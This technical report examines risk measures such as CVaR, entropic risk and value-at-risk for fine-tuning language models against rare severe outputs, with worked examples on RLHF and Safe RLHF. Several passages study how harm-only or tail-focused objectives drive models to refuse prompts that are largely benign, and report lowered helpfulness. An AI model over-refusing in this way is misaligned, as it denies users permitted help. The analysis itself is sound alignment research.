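# Choosing a risk measure for fine-tuning language models against rare severe outputs

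## Why an average score can hide rare severe outputs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already predict text. Developers use it to make the model's replies more helpful or less harmful, and most methods score replies and adjust the model to raise the average score. A risk measure summarizes the range of possible outcomes in one number, usually giving bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. Financial risk managers and actuaries use risk measures to judge exposure to large losses. Researchers have started applying them to language models because a chatbot can do well in almost every conversation and still, on rare occasions, produce something bad enough to matter more than all the rest.

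### Training on an average

A *prompt* is the text that a language model receives. The model builds its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats a language model as a policy. The notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ means the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The whole reply counts as a single action, and in the standard setup one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

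Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a score for every reply, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers learn the score from people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the recipe in three steps:

1. Human labelers write examples of good replies, and a pretrained model learns to imitate them.
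2. Labelers rank several replies to the same prompt (between four and nine, in OpenAI's case), and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply people prefer.
3. The first model practices on new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts it toward replies that the reward model scores highly.

The difference between two replies' reward scores is the log odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring reply, so a difference of 2 means about an 88% chance. A single score has no such meaning on its own, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

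The third step maximizes what has become the standard fine-tuning objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given prompt, it equals the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over replies from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy often gives replies that the reference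 policy almost never gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Training penalizes the policy for drifting because the reward model is only a learned stand-in for human judgment, and it is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within that range and partly to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without some restraint, a policy can find replies that score well but read badly. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that can be followed but reaches wildly wrong answers. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include the penalty. Some recent methods omit it when a program can check the answer directly, as in mathematics or coding, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026).

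It would be easy to take the KL penalty for a safety device, and against rare severe outputs it is a weak one. The policy that maximizes the objective has a known form, which Matrenok and colleagues restate:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a bad reply scores 3 points below a good one. Training then cuts the odds of the bad reply against the good one by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. It does not cut them to zero. Any reply that was possible under the reference policy remains possible at the optimum, as long as its score is finite, and the penalty itself contains no information about harm.

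The reward term is an average, so it counts each outcome in proportion to its probability. Removing a 1,000-point loss that occurs once in a thousand replies therefore improves the objective as much as making every reply one point better. If the one-point improvement is easier to learn, training will tend to produce it first.

Rare harmful outputs have been measured in real models, though the measurements count harmful answers of any severity. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (trick phrasings). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always picking the likeliest next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4,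 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. The sampling method changed along with the number of samples, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. But for all five models, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily as samples accumulated.

These requests were hostile, so such answers would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic. But at a million queries a day, even a harm with a probability of one in a million per query would occur about once a day. Ordinary testing would probably miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

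### Safe RLHF and the expected-cost constraint

One solution is to score harm separately from helpfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer is judged more helpful and the refusal less harmful, but a single ranking would force the worker to combine these judgments.

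They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, as before, and a *cost model* $C(x,y)$ on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The workers also checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe or unsafe. Because the cost model was also trained on these labels, a positive cost marks a harmful reply and a negative cost a safe one, whereas the reward model's zero has no such meaning.

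Dai and colleagues began with the constraint one would want, namely $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every reply the policy might give. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because it covers all potential replies, and replaced it with a constraint on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

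The constant $d$ sets how strict the requirement is. They trained the policy to maximize the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the average cost, raising $\lambda$ when the policy broke the constraint and lowering it when the policy satisfied it with some margin. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%.

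An average cost can hide a rare severe reply because safe replies can have negative costs, which offset positive ones. If 999 replies each have a cost of −1 and one reply has a cost of 999, the average is zero, and with $d = 0$ the policy satisfies the constraint. The cost model's training loss also sets no lower limit on a safe reply's cost, since a more negative cost always fits the "safe" label slightly better. A policy can therefore offset a harmful reply to one prompt by being safer than it needs to be on another, perhaps by refusing a borderline question.

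*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its smallest example has two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which passes even though one of the two replies is unsafe. The paper also reports a case from practice, in which the starting model's average cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer. If a model can meet the constraint with nearly half of its replies unsafe, it can also meet it with one unsafe reply in a thousand.

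Their remedy replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so a safe reply counts as zero and can no longer offset an unsafe one. In the same experiment, the number of unsafe replies fell. If the average of $\max(C,0)$ reached zero, the policy would have no unsafe replies, except any with probability zero. Rectifying the costs prevents offsetting, but the penalty is still an average, so when it is above zero, it is the same for a cost of 1,000 in one reply out of a thousand as for a cost of 1 in every reply.

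*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and provides a guarantee that holds with high probability. This guarantee still applies to expected cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that expected cost is a single statistic of the cost distribution, so constraining it can miss rare catastrophes no matter how strictly the constraint is enforced. They constrain the whole distribution instead.

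### Losses, quantiles and tails

Papers differ on whether larger values are better or worse. Dai and colleagues use a cost, where larger is worse. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method with a safety score, where larger is better, so its constraint has a "greater than or equal" sign where the original has "less than or equal". Much of reinforcement learning uses returns, where low values are bad.

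Below, $X$ is a *loss*, meaning the harm score of one output or one conversation, with larger values worse. Costs already follow this convention, but safety scores and returns need their sign changed.

The loss $X$ is random because the next prompt is unknown and the policy samples its reply. Pooling both sources of randomness gives one distribution of losses over all traffic. The distribution of losses for replies to a single prompt may look quite different.

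For a number $u$ between 0 and 1, the $u$-*quantile* of $X$ is the smallest value $q$ for which $P(X \le q) \ge u$. If we sort 1,000 equally likely conversations from the smallest loss to the largest, the 0.99-quantile is the 990th loss. The *tail* is the worst part of the distribution, and the *tail fraction* $\alpha$ is the share of the distribution it contains. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the tail consists of the ten worst conversations.

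In this report, $\alpha$ is the fraction of outputs, counted from the worst, that a risk measure covers. Many papers, including that of Chittepu and colleagues, use $\alpha$ for the remaining fraction, so a level of 0.99 in their notation corresponds to $\alpha = 0.01$ here. A reader who misses the difference will think that a measure covers nearly all outputs when it covers only the worst 1%.

A *risk measure* $\rho$ takes the distribution of $X$ and returns one number, which training then tries to make small. The average is the simplest case. Conditional value-at-risk averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses, entropic risk weights losses exponentially, and spectral and distortion measures let the developer choose how much weight each part of the distribution receives. Any of them can take the place of expected cost in a constraint:

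$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(X) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest risk the developer will accept. A developer who cares only about harm can instead minimize $\rho(X)$ directly, with the KL penalty added on.

### Three policies with the same average

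Take three policies that are equally helpful and equally far from the reference policy, and that differ only in how they spread their losses.

| Policy | Loss | How often | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 (otherwise 0) | probability 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 5 (otherwise 0) | probability 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | always | 1 |

Over a million conversations, policy A produces about 1,000 disasters, each with a harm score of about 1,000, and is otherwise harmless. Policy B produces about 200,000 moderately bad outputs that score about 5 each, and policy C produces a slightly bad output, scoring about 1, every time. The total loss is about a million for each policy, so an expected-cost constraint either admits all three or rejects all three, and the standard objective provides no basis for choosing between them. This comparison relies on the strong assumption that a score of 1,000 represents a thousand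 times as much harm as a score of 1.

Policy A is also the most likely to look good in testing. A test of 100 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding no loss, giving an average of zero. The same test would show policy C's average exactly and would almost certainly find some of policy B's failures. Most people would not consider the three policies equally safe, though they might well disagree about which is worst. We test each risk measure below on these three policies.

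## When the choice of risk measure changes the best policy

Policies A, B and C have the same average loss, so ranking them requires comparing other features of their loss distributions. Some pairs of policies are easier to rank because one policy's loss is *stochastically smaller* than the other's. A loss $X$ is stochastically smaller than a loss $X'$ if, for every threshold $t$, $X$ is no more likely than $X'$ to exceed $t$: $P(X > t) \le P(X' > t)$. Statisticians call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*.

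A risk measure is *monotone* if it never falls when the loss gets worse in some outcomes and better in none. It is *law-invariant* if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. The average, value-at-risk (the loss exceeded in only a fraction $\alpha$ of cases), conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), entropic risk, and the spectral and distortion measures have both properties. A measure with both never assigns a higher risk to a stochastically smaller loss. If we draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and take the $u$-quantile of each loss, each loss keeps its distribution and therefore its risk. The stochastically smaller loss is then no larger in any draw, so by monotonicity its risk is no higher. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) gives a formal version of this equivalence.

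These measures can therefore disagree only about policies that dominance leaves unordered. There are many of those, because dominance can never order two different distributions with the same mean. It also can't rank Policy A against the others, since A has the smallest chance of any loss but the only chance of a loss above 5. Chittepu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to require that a trained policy's costs be stochastically smaller than the reference policy's. They settled for a target on the total improvement, summed over the quantiles that improved. As they note, meeting the target does not certify dominance. A policy could meet it with large gains on ordinary outcomes while its worst outcomes got worse.

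### Two cases in which every measure agrees

Suppose harm is all that counts, and the policy can answer each prompt without affecting its answers to others. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\ell^*(x)$ for the smallest loss that any reply to $x$ can have. Whatever reply $Y$ the policy draws,

$$\ell(x,Y) \ge \ell^*(x) \quad\text{in every outcome, so}\quad \rho(\ell(x,Y)) \ge \rho(\ell^*(x))$$

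for every monotone $\rho$. A policy that always gives a lowest-loss reply attains the right-hand side, so no policy beats it under any of these measures. Shapiro, in *Interchangeability principle and dynamic equations in risk averse stochastic programming*, proves a general version for decisions made after a random event.

The converse can fail, because a policy can minimize $\rho$ overall without giving the best reply to every prompt. In an example adapted from Shapiro, the best available replies to two prompts have losses of 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is the worst-case loss, it equals 1 whether the reply to the easier prompt has a loss of 0 or ½, so a policy that gives a needlessly harmful reply can also be optimal. CVaR has the same weakness because it averages only the losses in the tail. A developer who minimizes only the average loss in the worst 1% of outputs may leave avoidable mild harm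 in the other 99%.

The measures also agree when harm is scored as yes or no. If $X$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the harm rate $p = P(X=1)$ fixes the whole distribution. A law-invariant measure is therefore a function $h(p)$, and $h$ never decreases as $p$ rises, because a higher harm rate gives a stochastically larger loss. So the policy with the lowest harm rate is optimal for every such measure. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proves this for quantiles, CVaR, entropic risk and several other families.

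Risk measures that agree on the best policy can still differ in how useful they are for finding it. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR of a yes-or-no loss with harm rate $p$ is $\min(1, p/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, harm rates of 2% and 30% both give a CVaR of 1. Entropic risk rises strictly with $p$, so it has no such ties.

When a classifier only labels replies safe or unsafe, every risk measure selects a point on the same curve, even with a KL penalty or a helpfulness score added. This curve gives the best achievable trade-off between helpfulness and KL divergence at each harm rate. A constraint $h(p) \le \tau$ is equivalent to a cap on the harm rate $p$, so the developer might as well set the cap directly.

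The argument requires $\rho$ to apply to the loss of each individual reply. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, such that at least four of the five are right on any given example. For a single classifier, the average error over the worst 10% of examples is 1. If we pick a classifier at random each time and average the error on each example before selecting the worst 10%, that average falls to 0.2, while accuracy stays at 90%. Averaging first turns each example's yes-or-no loss into an error rate, so the result also depends on how evenly the errors are spread across examples.

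Some ordinary fine-tuning methods have a similar structure. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximize an increasing function of the probability of a right answer to each prompt when answers are graded only as right or wrong. The shape of that function does not affect which policy is best for a single prompt, but it can when the same network handles many prompts and improving on some makes it worse on others.

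### What makes the measures disagree

Unpredictable users are one reason the best policy can depend on the choice of risk measure. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. All the randomness within a single reply therefore comes from the model, which could remove it by always giving the same reply to the same prompt.

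The model cannot remove its uncertainty about the user. Suppose one in a thousand users who ask an ambiguous question means to misuse the answer. A detailed answer has a loss of 1,000 for that user and 0 for the others. A vague answer is slightly unhelpful to everyone and has a loss of 1 for each user. These are policies A and C. Which answer has the lower loss depends on the user, so the first agreement result does not apply, and the best policy depends on the risk measure. Every further message from the user adds uncertainty of this kind.

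With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the risk measure even when the users are perfectly predictable. The trained policy keeps some of the reference policy's bad replies, and the choice of risk measure affects which ones are worth removing at the expense of a larger penalty.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. The first agreement result assumes a policy that can fit its reply to each prompt, and *Risk-Adaptive Local Decision Rules* (2023) explicitly makes the same assumption, that the set of decision rules is rich enough to track the best decision as circumstances vary. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes it more careful about chemistry may make it worse at cooking. At the other extreme, Zhai and colleagues point out that a classifier flexible enough to make no errors on its training examples has zero average loss and zero tail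 loss, so there is no trade-off between the two, though only on those examples.

If the loss counts only harm, a refusal will often be a lowest-loss reply. By the first agreement result, refusing everything would then be optimal under every monotone risk measure. No choice of $\rho$ fixes this, so the objective has to reward useful answers separately. The risk measure then affects which answers the policy gives up.

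Suppose that for 10% of prompts, every answer has a loss of 1. For another 10%, one answer in a thousand has a loss of 1,000 and the rest have none. Other prompts are harmless, refusals have no loss, and the developer can refuse only one of these two kinds of prompt. The average loss is 0.1 whichever kind the policy refuses. However, the average over the worst 1% of replies is 10 if the policy refuses the first kind and 1 if it refuses the second. A developer who minimizes this tail average will therefore refuse the second kind, even though 999 in 1,000 answers to those prompts would have been fine.

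There is some evidence that certain risk measures reduce helpfulness in practice. Chittepu and colleagues tried seven weightings of the cost quantiles. Three of them, based on value-at-risk, CVaR and a linear weighting, produced models that scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF did. The other four did about as well as Safe RLHF. A reward model scored helpfulness and did not count refusals, so the lower scores may have other causes.

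In all of these cases, a pooled measure can change the trade-off only if harm is scored in degrees. With a yes-or-no score, every measure gives the same trade-off curve.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, we can work out how a risk measure and a KL penalty combine. Write $p(y)$ for the trained policy's probability of reply $y$ and $q(y)$ for the reference policy's. The developer minimizes

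$$J(p) = \rho(p) + \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y p(y) = 1,$$

where $\rho(p)$ is the risk of the loss when replies follow $p$. Let $D(y)$ be the derivative of $\rho$ with respect to $p(y)$, the rate at which risk rises as reply $y$ becomes more likely. At a minimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot help, so the derivative of $J$ must be the same for every reply:

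$$D(y) + \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \beta = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, q(y)\, \exp\!\big(-D(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the average loss, $D(y) = \ell(y)$, and this is the standard formula with the negative loss as the reward.

Suppose the average *squared* loss replaces the average loss, so that $D(y) = \ell(y)^2$. With $\beta = 10$, training on the average loss cuts the odds of a reply with a loss of 10, relative to a harmless one, by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Training on the average squared loss cuts them by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. As with the standard objective, the odds never reach zero while $D$ is finite.

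In both of these cases, $D(y)$ depends only on the reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that ordinary fine-tuning amounts to bringing the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a fixed target distribution. For most risk measures, $D$ also depends on $p$, so the target changes with the policy. For instance, whether a reply belongs to the worst 1% depends on how often the policy gives even worse ones. The formula is then an equation that the policy must satisfy, and the policy can't be calculated directly from it. *InfAlign* (2024) arrives at a similar pair of coupled equations for language models whose replies go through a further procedure after training, such as picking the best of several samples. One could try to solve such an equation by repeatedly calculating $D$ for the current policy and fine-tuning with $-D$ as the reward.

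A policy that satisfies the equation is *stationary*, meaning no small change improves it to first order, but it may still be far from the best. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) proves, in a more general setting, that the stationary solution is the unique minimizer when the function added to the KL term is convex in the probabilities. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) explains that CVaR and the spectral measures are concave in the probabilities, so that guarantee does not cover them.

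Suppose harm is binary, the reference policy answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$. The CVaR of the reference policy is 1, and it stays at 1 if the harm rate moves slightly in either direction. The reference policy is therefore stationary, with $J = 1$. A policy that almost never gives the harmful reply is also stationary, with $J \approx 0.05$. Fine-tuning starts at the reference policy, where the exact gradient is zero, so it may never find the better policy. Minimizing average harm would have lowered the harm rate from the first step.

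There is a way around this for CVaR. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which concerns diffusion models (widely used to generate images), minimizes a mixture of average loss and CVaR plus a KL penalty. Fixing the threshold at which the tail begins leaves an ordinary average-loss problem with a modified loss. One can solve that problem for a range of thresholds and keep the best answer.

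### Pooled and per-prompt tails

With many prompts, the developer must also choose between a pooled and a per-prompt risk measure. A *pooled* measure is $\rho(X)$ computed over all traffic at once. A *per-prompt* measure applies $\rho$ to the replies to each prompt separately and then averages the results. The formula for the optimal policy still holds with a pooled measure, but $D$ then depends on how the policy answers all the other prompts.

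Suppose 1% of prompts are hostile, half of the replies to each hostile prompt have a loss of 10, and every other reply has a loss of zero. Harmful replies make up 0.5% of all replies, which is half of the worst 1%, so the pooled average over the worst 1% is 5. If we instead average the worst 1% of replies to each prompt separately, we get 10 for each hostile prompt and zero for every other prompt, so the average over prompts is 0.1.

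| Situation | Mean loss | Pooled worst 1% | Per-prompt worst 1%, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts hostile, half the replies to them harmful | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 |
| The same, but only 2% of the replies to them harmful | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% of prompts hostile, half the replies to them harmful | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Any prompt gets a harmful reply 0.1% of the time | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Going from the first row to the second removes 96% of the harm but leaves the per-prompt measure unchanged, because the worst 1% of replies to each hostile prompt are as bad as before. The policy in the first row gives five times as many harmful replies as the one in the last row, yet its per-prompt risk is ten times lower. Every harmful reply in the table has the same loss, so harm is effectively binary, and the second agreement result fails only because the measure is no longer applied to the pooled distribution.

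The pooled measure also has a drawback, because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In the third row it is twice as large as in the first, although the policy behaves identically. If a developer trains on far more hostile prompts than the model will receive in use, the tail may consist entirely of replies to them, in which case rare failures on ordinary prompts will not affect the measure. A per-prompt tail reflects those failures whichever prompts they occur on, so it seems better suited to finding occasional bad replies to innocent questions. The pooled tail is the more natural choice for limiting total severe harm.

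Published methods differ in whether they pool the tail across prompts or treat each prompt separately. Risk-Averse RLHF, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, pools it by drawing a batch of replies to many prompts and updating the policy on the lowest-scoring ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compute CVaR separately for each prompt and maximize the average. They attribute the same per-prompt formula to Risk-Averse RLHF, but it does not match the selection step that Chaudhary and colleagues describe.

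Liu and colleagues also put the KL penalty inside the risk measure. They subtract $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ from each reply's reward before finding the tail, so even a harmless reply can fall in the worst 1% if the policy makes it much more likely than the reference model does. The formula derived above assumes that the penalty stays outside the risk measure, so it does not describe their optimal policy.

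### Objective or constraint

A developer can put the risk measure in the objective, maximizing helpfulness minus $\lambda\rho(X)$, instead of imposing the constraint $\rho(X) \le \tau$. Choosing $\lambda$ requires deciding how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in risk, while choosing $\tau$ requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. A choice of $\tau$ may be easier to defend to a regulator, but it means little unless the harm scores are themselves meaningful.

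The two forms also differ in how much they encourage refusals. Once a policy satisfies the constraint, lowering its risk further doesn't improve the objective, so training doesn't encourage more refusals. When the risk is part of the objective, more refusals improve the objective as long as they reduce $\lambda\rho(X)$ by more than they reduce helpfulness.

For an average cost, Wachi and colleagues show that the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for a combined objective with the right multiplier $\lambda$. They also show that training for helpfulness first and then adjusting the result for safety can reach this policy. The two-step method works because the cost of a reply does not depend on the policy. With a general risk measure, $D$ does depend on the policy, so the safety step would need the values of $D$ for the final policy before that policy is known.

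With CVaR, there may be no multiplier $\lambda$ that gives the policy a constraint would select. Suppose we minimize $\lambda$ times the CVaR plus the KL divergence for the earlier prompt, which has a 5% harm rate under the reference policy. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.051, the reference policy is optimal. Just above that value, the optimal harm rate drops abruptly to about 0.03%. The constraint $\mathrm{CVaR} \le 0.5$ selects a harm rate of 0.5%, which no value of $\lambda$ makes optimal. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by trial and error could therefore see the model switch suddenly from no caution to extensive caution.

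The strictest constraint requires every possible reply to be safe. Peng and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a penalty that becomes infinite if any reply is unsafe. An infinite penalty can bring a reply's probability to zero, which a finite $D$ cannot. The constraint also requires every prompt to have at least one safe reply, which for many prompts may have to be a refusal. Any multiplier used in training is finite, and in their experiments a few replies in each batch were still unsafe at the end, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF's constraint on the average.

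## The coherence axioms and whether they fit harm

A constraint $\rho(X) \le \tau$ treats risk as an amount with a limit on it. The idea comes from banking, where $\rho(X)$ is the capital a bank must hold against a possible loss $X$. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for such a measure and called any measure that meets all of them *coherent*. For losses, the conditions are:

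| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ | A loss that is never larger is never riskier. |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ | A certain extra loss adds exactly its own amount. |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda \rho(X)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$ | Doubling every loss doubles the risk. |
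| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | Two losses together are no riskier than the two risks added up. |

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, applied these axioms to robots. They imagined an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do, and they assumed that all costs are in money. Harm scores usually aren't measured in money, so each axiom needs a new justification before it can be applied to them.

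### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to accept, but it is violated by the mean plus the variance, a measure engineers often use to discourage erratic behavior. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one robot controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller never has a lower cost than the first, yet it scores as less risky, at about 3.44 compared with 3.75. A language model trained on this measure could lower its measured risk by making its best replies worse.

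In finance, translation invariance means that adding 100 in cash to a position reduces its capital requirement by 100. Harm has no equivalent of cash, but the axiom is still useful in training because it ensures that adding the same constant to every harm score leaves the best policy unchanged. The average squared loss lacks this property. It rates a certain loss of 7 as less risky (49) than an even chance of 0 or 10 (50), but if we add 10 to every score, the figures become 289 and 250 and the order reverses. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) describes monotonicity and translation invariance as the minimum that the literature agrees on.

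Positive homogeneity requires that doubling every harm doubles the risk. If the developer has only switched from a 10-point scale to a 20-point scale, the harms themselves are the same, so the choice of policy shouldn't change. Under entropic risk, $\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$, the choice can change. With $\theta = 0.01$, a 1% chance of a loss of 100 has a risk of 1.7, so it is preferable to a certain loss of 2. After doubling, the gamble has a risk of 6.2 and the certain loss is 4, so the certain loss is preferable. Halving $\theta$ would cancel the change, but the developer would have to notice that the scale had changed.

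The answer is less clear if the harm itself doubles, so that each incident injures two people instead of one. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, objected to positive homogeneity because the owner of a very large financial position faces the extra risk of not being able to sell it in time at a fair price. Harm can also grow faster than the number of people injured. A hospital that copes with ten poisoned patients may not cope with a thousand. One could reply that if a thousand poisonings are more than a hundred times as bad as ten, the harm score should already be more than a hundred times as high, and homogeneity then causes no problem. I find this reply convincing in principle, but that is a demanding requirement for a learned harm score.

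### Adding harms together

Subadditivity is usually defended on the grounds that merging two banks should not create risk that neither had before. The axiom also stops a bank from lowering its capital requirement by splitting itself up on paper. For harmful outputs, its most natural use is to divide a risk budget between teams. Suppose one team works on dangerous medical advice and another on leaks of private data, and let $X$ and $Y$ be their respective losses in the same conversation. If each team keeps its own risk below 50, subadditivity guarantees that the risk of $X + Y$ is below 100.

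*Value-at-risk*, for many years the standard measure in finance, gives no such guarantee. At level $\alpha$, it is the smallest $x$ for which $P(X > x) \le \alpha$. Suppose the two kinds of harm are independent and each has a 0.8% chance of causing a loss of 100. At the worst-1% level, each has a value-at-risk of 0, because 0.8% is less than 1%. But the chance of at least one harm is

$$1 - 0.992^2 \approx 1.59\%,$$

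so the value-at-risk of the sum is 100. Both teams would report no risk at all, and the product they had built together would have a risk of 100. With CVaR, each team would report 80, and the combined figure would be about 101, well under the total of 160.

Value-at-risk also doesn't account for how bad the worst outcomes are. For the three policies with the same average loss, value-at-risk at the 1% level is 0 for policy A, 5 for policy B and 1 for policy C. Policy A, the one with the disasters, is therefore ranked safest, and would be even if each disaster had a loss of a billion. Requiring a value-at-risk of at most zero is the same as capping the probability of any loss at $\alpha$. Majumdar and Pavone consider such a cap suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not when the size of the loss matters. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards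 for banks, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its 2016 rules for market risk.

*Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) defends value-at-risk. It shows that if a merged insurer is allowed to hold less capital than its two parts did, the risk of losses beyond that capital can rise. It then adds a condition to prevent this and finds that value-at-risk, at a suitable level, is the most efficient capital requirement that meets the condition. The argument assumes that capital is expensive to hold and that someone else bears the losses it doesn't cover. A developer who limits $\rho(X)$ in training holds no capital in reserve, so the argument has little force for fine-tuning.

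### When the victims are different people

Diversification reduces an investor's risk because the same person owns both assets, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Excellent medical advice to one user does not offset the harm to another user who is poisoned. If $X$ and $Y$ are harms to different people, subadditivity bounds the risk of the total $X + Y$, which is the same whether the harm always falls on one group or is spread evenly.

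One alternative is to measure each group's risk separately and then combine the results. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) does this for the units of a system and penalizes differences between a unit's risk and the average. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) applies coherent measures to the losses of several groups, and notes that researchers have studied such collections of losses less than single ones. The method of combining groups also matters. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) points out that an analyst could lower a non-convex fairness measure just by dividing the groups into smaller ones, much as a bank might split itself up to save capital.

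A language model also can't diversify as an investor does. An investor can hold half of each of two assets, but a model that chooses randomly between two replies gives each user one whole reply. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) separates these two operations. Averaging two losses in every outcome can bring CVaR or entropic risk below the average of the two risks, but tossing a coin to decide which loss occurs never does.

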